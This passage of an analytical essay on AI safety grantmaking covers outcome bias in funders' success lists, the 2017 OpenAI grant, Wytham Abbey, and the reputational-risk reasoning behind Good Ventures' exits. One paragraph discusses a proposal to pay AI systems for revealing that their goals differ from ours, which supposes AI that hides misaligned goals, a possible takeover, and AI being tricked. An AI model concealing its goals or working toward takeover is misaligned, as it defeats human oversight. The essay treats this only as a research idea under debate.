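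Theorem works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software, including code written by AI, does what it should. It began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup with backing from Y Combinator. It is the only one of the three to have faced something like a market test, because investors later took an interest in it. But investors judge whether Theorem can make money, not whether it will prevent a catastrophe. If they would have funded it from the beginning, the donation achieved less than it appears to have.

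Berger and Oehlsen recall that assigning even a 10% chance to transformative AI by 2036 felt very bold in 2016. The subject itself made an AI safety grant a long shot then, even when the money went to a famous professor. Open Philanthropy's early decision to enter the field may therefore have been a bigger and better bet than its choice of any particular grantee. That would be good evidence for backing neglected causes, but not for preferring obscure people within them.

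### The missing failures

These cases cannot show how often risky grants succeed, because funders chose them after seeing the results. Manifund discloses that it asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past grants in hindsight, and included those ranked first to fifth and eighth among its "top hits". It argues that a few successes can prove a hits-based programme's value. They could, if they were large enough, measured properly and unlikely to have happened without the grants, but a few impressive examples do not show that a funder is good at choosing grants.

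Even a funder with no judgement would probably fund some major successes. If 3% of projects in a field become major successes, a funder that picks 100 projects at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a 58% chance of finding three or more. It could then publish a list of successes much like those of Manifund and Coefficient Giving, but rating it highly because of that list would be outcome bias.

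Failures are harder to find than successes. *Incentives and Creativity* opens with the story of Mario Capecchi, whom NIH reviewers advised in 1980 to drop a project on altering genes in mammals. He put most of his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the results in 2007. Papers are much less likely to open with scientists who ignored similar advice and failed. The study could not count all the failures among its own subjects either, since researchers may abandon an unsuccessful project without publishing anything. Failed AI safety projects may leave even less evidence, because many consist of one person who spends a six-month grant on an idea and then takes another job.

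Alongside its list of wins, Coefficient Giving admits that it has sometimes wished other funders had made different bets from its own, but it names no grant that failed. Berger also did not name the technical grants that had disappointed him. These admissions are evidence that the funder has had failures, but outsiders cannot calculate a success rate from them.

Later funding is a particularly unreliable measure of success. Funders in this small field know one another and often rely on the same advisers, so when several of them support a project, they may just share the same opinion. The first grant can also create the track record that later funders look for. Suppose only one of two equally good research groups gets $100,000. It hires people, publishes, and raises $5 million two years later, while the other breaks up. The first grant caused the later growth, but that growth does not show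 that the grantmaker chose the better group.

A fairer test would start from every grant in a given year. Manifund lists all its regrants on a public dashboard, so an outsider could take those from 2023, define success before looking at the results, and then find out what happened to each one. The Austrian evaluators got their figure for failures by asking the grantees. The grantees may have found it easier to be honest because the funder had promised from the start to accept failure.

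## When is caution justified, and was it justified here?

A promise to accept failure, like the Austrian fund's, is easy to defend when the worst a project can do is achieve nothing. But some AI safety grants can do harm: they can speed up dangerous research, embarrass the donor's other grantees, or turn politicians against AI safety as a whole. Good Ventures could not ignore the last two dangers, as a small funder mostly can, because it supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money by Todd's estimate, and trouble over one grant could spread to many others.

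### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's most disputed AI grant, and one of its boldest, was $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it recommended the grant mainly for the partnership. It wanted to encourage alignment research inside OpenAI, get to know leading researchers, and be close to an organisation that might matter enormously if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It justified the size of the grant in hits-based terms, as a large investment in a relatively small chance of very large impact.

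The published explanation does not discuss whether the grant might bring dangerous AI closer, which critics have since called its most important possible harm. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that year's expenses.

Someone involved in the grant later reviewed the messages from 2016, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant. In their view, it would probably have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit company sooner, so the grant may even have slowed it down. A sceptic replied that this kind of research is partly luck, and that an extra $30 million raises a laboratory's chance of a breakthrough at least slightly, because it can run more experiments before it has to impress investors.

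Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI may have mattered more than the money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the main thing OpenAI got was Open Philanthropy's public backing as a safety venture. The grant was, by his count, larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the endorsement persuaded talented people to join OpenAI, some of them would have worked on safety and others on making AI more powerful. One defender of the grant thought that people with longtermist motives had sped up AI by six months to three years by working there, though he did not think the grant was the reason most of them joined.

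Opinions of the board seat have changed with the news. In July 2023 a commenter thought the grant had been worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment. That November the board, which by then included Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days and Toner left the board. Critics took this as proof that the seat had brought little influence, but if the dismissal had lasted, many of them would presumably have called the grant a triumph. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel before these events, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal. But he called the claim that OpenAI was a negative force "highly debatable" and said it would probably take the risks more seriously than whatever company might have existed in its place.

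Nobody has settled whether the grant did more good than harm, but the published reasoning is easier to judge. Karnofsky's essay had told funders to consider the worst plausible case. For money given to a laboratory trying to build transformative AI, the worst case was that the laboratory would succeed sooner and unsafely. Hoffman's criticism appeared within weeks, so doubts about the grant are not all hindsight. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. Under those conditions, a funder has good reason to ask someone without such ties to write the strongest case against the grant.

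Even a hits-based funder should refuse a type of grant that does more harm than good on average, because making more such grants only adds to the harm.

### How much would a scandal have to cost?

Reputational risk needs a separate calculation, because a project can work perfectly and still embarrass its donor. A simple test compares the grant's surplus value, meaning the good it does beyond the next-best use of the money, with the expected damage to everything else the donor funds. The grant passes if:

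surplus value > chance of a scandal × share of the portfolio's value lost × value of the portfolio

Suppose a grant has a surplus of $2 million and a 2% chance of causing a scandal, and the donor's portfolio is worth $350 million. These numbers are invented.

| Share of the portfolio's value lost in a scandal | Expected cost | Should the donor make the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.07m | Yes |
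| 10% | $0.7m | Yes |
| 29% | About $2m | Roughly break-even |
| 50% | $3.5m | No |

Moskovitz and his critics mostly disagreed about the figures in the first column. A large donor should accept many scandals if each means a week of bad press, but even a 2% chance of one is too high if it would lead officials to stop meeting grantees, researchers to avoid the field and other donors to leave.

The break-even point is the same for a whole category of grants. Moskovitz excluded categories because he could not tell beforehand which grants he would regret. A donor who makes 50 grants like the invented grant should expect about one scandal. Excluding all 50 gives up $100 million of surplus to avoid that scandal, which is worthwhile only if a scandal destroys more than about 29% of the portfolio's value. Expecting to regret an occasional grant is therefore not enough to justify excluding the whole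 category.

A small donor can be bolder. With a $35 million portfolio, the grant would pass even if a scandal destroyed everything the donor funded, because the expected cost would be only $0.7 million. This is a good reason for a dominant donor to leave some controversial work to others. But that division of work helps only if outsiders can tell the donors apart, and Moskovitz had found after FTX's collapse that they often could not. A small donor whose scandal would hurt the whole field ought to count that damage too.

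The donor's own reaction to bad press is also part of the damage. If a year of bad press led Moskovitz to give 10% less to AI safety, a $350 million portfolio would lose $35 million, even if no official or researcher had changed their mind. Only he could estimate that loss. This is an odd justification for caution, because the donor's discomfort both causes the damage and justifies avoiding it, but grantees would still lose the money.

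### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford, is the best test of the reputational premise. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run it for conferences on reducing catastrophic risks. The grants went to the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. It bought the abbey in April 2022 and later sold it for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The project was an expensive failure, although the £11.35 million difference between the grants and the sale price overstates the loss, because the grants also paid for renovation and running costs, and the venue hosted events while it was open.

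The press and many effective altruists found a manor house hard to reconcile with a movement that preached frugal giving. Berger, who was co-chief executive when Open Philanthropy made the decision, later said he should have objected. He had thought the purchase posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself, and had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm people who had nothing to do with it. The test is meant to measure this kind of spreading damage, and Berger had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

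The Wytham grant gives less support to the case for avoiding strange ideas. A conference centre is not a strange idea, and Open Philanthropy had modelled this one on venues funded by respected foundations. The grant caused trouble because it looked extravagant, so Berger wanted a higher bar for grants that might look profligate or irresponsible, while still accepting bets that could fail embarrassingly. That rule would have prevented the Wytham grant but still allowed research on digital minds.

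The abbey's sale is also weaker evidence of fear than it looks. Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation of the venue, said that he based his recommendation mainly on cost-effectiveness, whereas some critics had assumed that Open Philanthropy withdrew its support to improve its image. The abbey cost more to run than Open Philanthropy would pay for its benefits under the new funding bar, though the project would comfortably have passed the old one. Public relations was among Daniel's ten most important considerations but not his top three, and it mattered mostly because some organisations might not want to hold events there. He admitted that if he had recommended renewing the grant, senior staff or the donors would probably have examined it more closely than usual.

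No published estimate shows how many donations, recruits or meetings were lost because of the controversy. The damage was real, but nobody knows whether it was closer to 1% of the portfolio's value or 10%. The same charity had a much worse crisis after FTX, one of its funders, went bankrupt. Civil Society reports that the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, investigated and found weaknesses in the charity's governance, but also found that the trustees had tried to correct them at the earliest opportunity. By November 2023 the charity had decided to turn its projects into separate organisations. That crisis shows how badly a charity can be harmed when one of its donors is accused of fraud, which is a different risk from making an awkward grant.

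### The policy fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article worried that a billionaire's network was pushing policymakers to focus on speculative catastrophes and to adopt rules that might favour the leading AI companies.

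This kind of attack is serious for a funder of policy work, because a fellow is useful only if officials trust them. A congressional office can also drop an adviser much faster than a laboratory can drop a line of research. If one party saw AI safety as its opponents' project, even groups that had never taken the donor's money might lose access too. Muehlhauser had seen cases where a policy group could do more good with little or no Good Ventures money, partly because of the donor's links to particular grantees and AI companies.

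But the coverage did not end the programme. More than a year later, Muehlhauser named the Horizon fellows among the grantees that Good Ventures directly funded and that regularly worked with Republicans, and he expected such work to increase. The programme's survival shows that Good Ventures would put up with hostile coverage for work it believed in. The article may still have led some offices to quietly decide against taking a fellow, and nobody can count those.

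A reader of the 2024 announcement had noticed that most bad press concerned areas Good Ventures was keeping, though the reader thought Wytham might be an exception. The fellows fit this pattern. Moskovitz was probably right that doing less would still attract less criticism, but the reduction may have been small. The abandoned areas had received under 5% of his foundation's grantmaking, so if every dollar attracted the same amount of hostile coverage, leaving them would have removed under 5% of that coverage.

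The reader's observation doesn't prove that those areas were safe either. If they received exactly 5% of the money and were no more provocative per dollar than the rest, there would be a 36% chance that none of 20 independent hostile articles would target them. If they were three times as provocative, the chance would fall to about 5%. Counting the articles would therefore be informative, but nobody seems to have done it. Moskovitz's fear about digital minds was at least plausible. One commenter, who could easily imagine the hostile headline, found that even well-educated friends thought it strange to spend money on the welfare of machines that did not yet exist.

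### The costs of playing safe

The scandal test should also count the damage from refusing grants, which can reduce the value of the rest of a portfolio. Habryka thought it had. He thought the unusual work that Good Ventures was leaving belonged to the same intellectual tradition that had first attracted other large donors to AI safety, including Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. He believed such donors had come because of places like MIRI, LessWrong and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers followed strange arguments wherever they led.

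Moskovitz asked Habryka to say more, and Habryka answered from his impressions of these donors. His answer is hard to test, because nobody knows which grants a future donor will admire. But the possible loss is large compared with the hypothetical grant. If dropping unusual work created a 10% chance of losing a donor who would have given $35 million, the expected cost would be $3.5 million, the same as in the worst row of the table.

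Avoiding a subject can also cut off ideas that nobody had classified under it. In the same discussion Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, suggested that people might one day offer AI systems payment for revealing that their goals differ from ours. He thought this could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that it depended on research into what AI systems want and whether they have interests. Wei Dai, another longtime contributor to the field, was sceptical, pointing out that it would be easier to trick an AI into believing in such an offer than to make an honest one it had reason to trust. The idea might well fail, but a donor who stopped funding work on digital minds because of how the subject sounded would also have stopped funding research that the proposal depends on.

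Self-censorship is the harm that is hardest for outsiders to see. Applicants may tone down their criticism of a donor or abandon an idea before anyone has rejected it. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff. Self-censorship would matter less in a field with many donors, where an applicant could take the idea elsewhere, but in 2024 the other funders in AI safety were short of money.

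One reasonable reply is that if other donors paid for the strange work, the field would keep its variety and its largest funder would keep a reputation for being sensible. One commenter doubted that both could happen, because many independent donors would probably take less care of the movement's image than Good Ventures did, and some scandals would follow.

### Would formal rules help?

Some critics of Open Philanthropy wanted its grantmaking to be more disciplined rather than more daring. The longest such critique came in June 2025 from the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had closed for lack of money. He looked up the staff who made AI safety grants at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had previously made grants at a traditional foundation.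 A few had worked for mainstream charities, but in other roles.

He argued that this left the funders ignorant of ordinary methods. For five years he had helped to run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties in the western United States. Applicants knew in advance how many points each criterion was worth, independent judges scored the criteria that had no objective measure, and the scores were public. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar criteria and score each application against them. Staff could still overrule the result if they wrote down why.

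The rejections his group received illustrate his objection. In its email, Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking about policy but doubted its political skills and lobbying record, and gave no scores. Open Philanthropy's published criteria for AI governance grants cover six subjects, including track record, cost-effectiveness and awareness of risk, and he could connect the email to three of them at most. Longview gave no reasons specific to his group. He had a grievance, since all five funders had turned the group down. More detailed rejections might also have been no more favourable. But he was right that no one could check whether the funders applied their own criteria consistently.

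Some of the funders he described were more formal than others. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers score applications from −5 to 5 and approve those whose average exceeds a threshold, while the S-process turns each recommender's opinions into explicit curves. Neither method requires people to explain how they reached their numbers. One fund manager once suggested counting "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so that a project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 of them. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement.

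A points system works best when results are easy to count, such as the number of people housed. AI safety work rarely produces such results, and grantees may chase whatever earns points. Another grantmaker worried that advocacy groups would arrange hundreds of useless meetings if meetings raised their scores. The critic replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and that for a $1 million grant, a five-page scoring guide would be hard enough to cheat.

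Hits-based funders also have a more basic worry that written criteria will favour grants that are easy to justify. Whether they do depends on which qualities earn points. In this invented example, two sets of criteria lead to opposite verdicts on the same proposals, each marked out of ten.

| Criterion | Weight in first set | Weight in second set | Famous institute | Unknown theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
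| Track record | 50% | – | 9 | 2 |
| Measurable output | 30% | – | 9 | 2 |
| Value if it succeeds | 20% | 50% | 3 | 10 |
| Lack of other funding | – | 30% | 2 | 9 |
| Low chance of harm | – | 20% | 9 | 8 |
| **Total under first set** | | | **7.8** | **3.6** |
| **Total under second set** | | | **3.9** | **9.3** |

The second set is just as formal as the first, and staff who used it would fund the theorist. In practice, they would also need to estimate the chance of success, but they could accept a low chance. However, they may drift towards the first set, because track records are easier to defend than guesses about value.

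Outside checks can also be done without judging a proposal's merits, as FTX's screening of its regrantors' proposals was. A reviewer with no ties to Karnofsky could have assessed how the OpenAI grant would affect the speed of AI progress without asking whether the grant was likely to succeed. Such checks make harm less likely while still leaving a funder free to make grants that will probably achieve nothing.

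### Was the caution of 2023 and 2024 justified?

Moskovitz and Tuna were entitled to stop, since they owed nobody a grant. Moskovitz said he was only trying to act in line with his own values again, not Habryka's. Habryka accepted Moskovitz's right to protect his reputation but did not think this was a good altruistic argument for stopping. Both positions are reasonable, because a donor may be entitled to make a choice that is bad for AI safety.

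A dominant donor has some duties when it leaves an area. Its earlier grants led people to take jobs and found organisations that depended on it, as one reader pointed out. The reader compared a sudden exit from a whole area to a mass layoff, for which American law calls for longer notice, and argued elsewhere that people planning a career need to know which subjects the largest funder has ruled out. Good Ventures never published a list, and Muehlhauser confirmed its limits on right-of-centre advocacy only after a reader asked. Moskovitz feared that more detail would give critics more to attack. That risk was real, but Good Ventures should still have published a short list of subjects it would not fund, so that founders knew to look for other donors before spending months on an application.

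In AI safety, the decisions of 2023 and 2024 deserve different verdicts. Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar in early 2023 was a reasonable response to having less money and more applicants, even though funding had become abundant by 2026. FTX's fraud, however, was not evidence that its grantees' work was bad. The plan to spend the money over 20 to 50 years is easier to criticize. At the 5% return used in the earlier example, a ten-year plan would have allowed annual spending of about 13% of the capital, compared with 8% under a 20-year plan. Anyone who thought in early 2023 that the critical period might end within a decade had a good argument for spending faster.

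Open Philanthropy was right to take more care about possible harm, and the OpenAI grant suggests that it should have done so sooner. Berger's higher bar for anything that looked extravagant was also justified, and it did the field little harm.

The 2024 exits are harder to defend as a way of protecting the field. By then Wytham and the policy fellows had shown that bad publicity could spread, but neither was known to have destroyed close to 29% of the portfolio's value. The subjects Good Ventures abandoned had apparently attracted less criticism than the ones it kept. Good Ventures also knew that it was passing up good opportunities and could see that few donors were ready to replace it. On that evidence, ending funding for whole subjects was probably too cautious.

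The better argument for the exits is that Moskovitz's attention was limited and he wanted to give more of it to AI safety. A donor exhausted by defending work he only half believes in may give less to everything. AI safety may have benefited overall if leaving a few small areas kept him committed to this larger one. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, but he was in a better position than anyone else to know.

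That argument does not apply to grants that posed little risk but that staff could not quickly show to be safe. If Habryka was right that staff had stopped proposing them, the field lost good projects and the donor's reputation gained almost nothing. Good Ventures could have limited the demands on its time and still considered the best of these grants, for example by letting each team propose a fixed number of exceptions a year.
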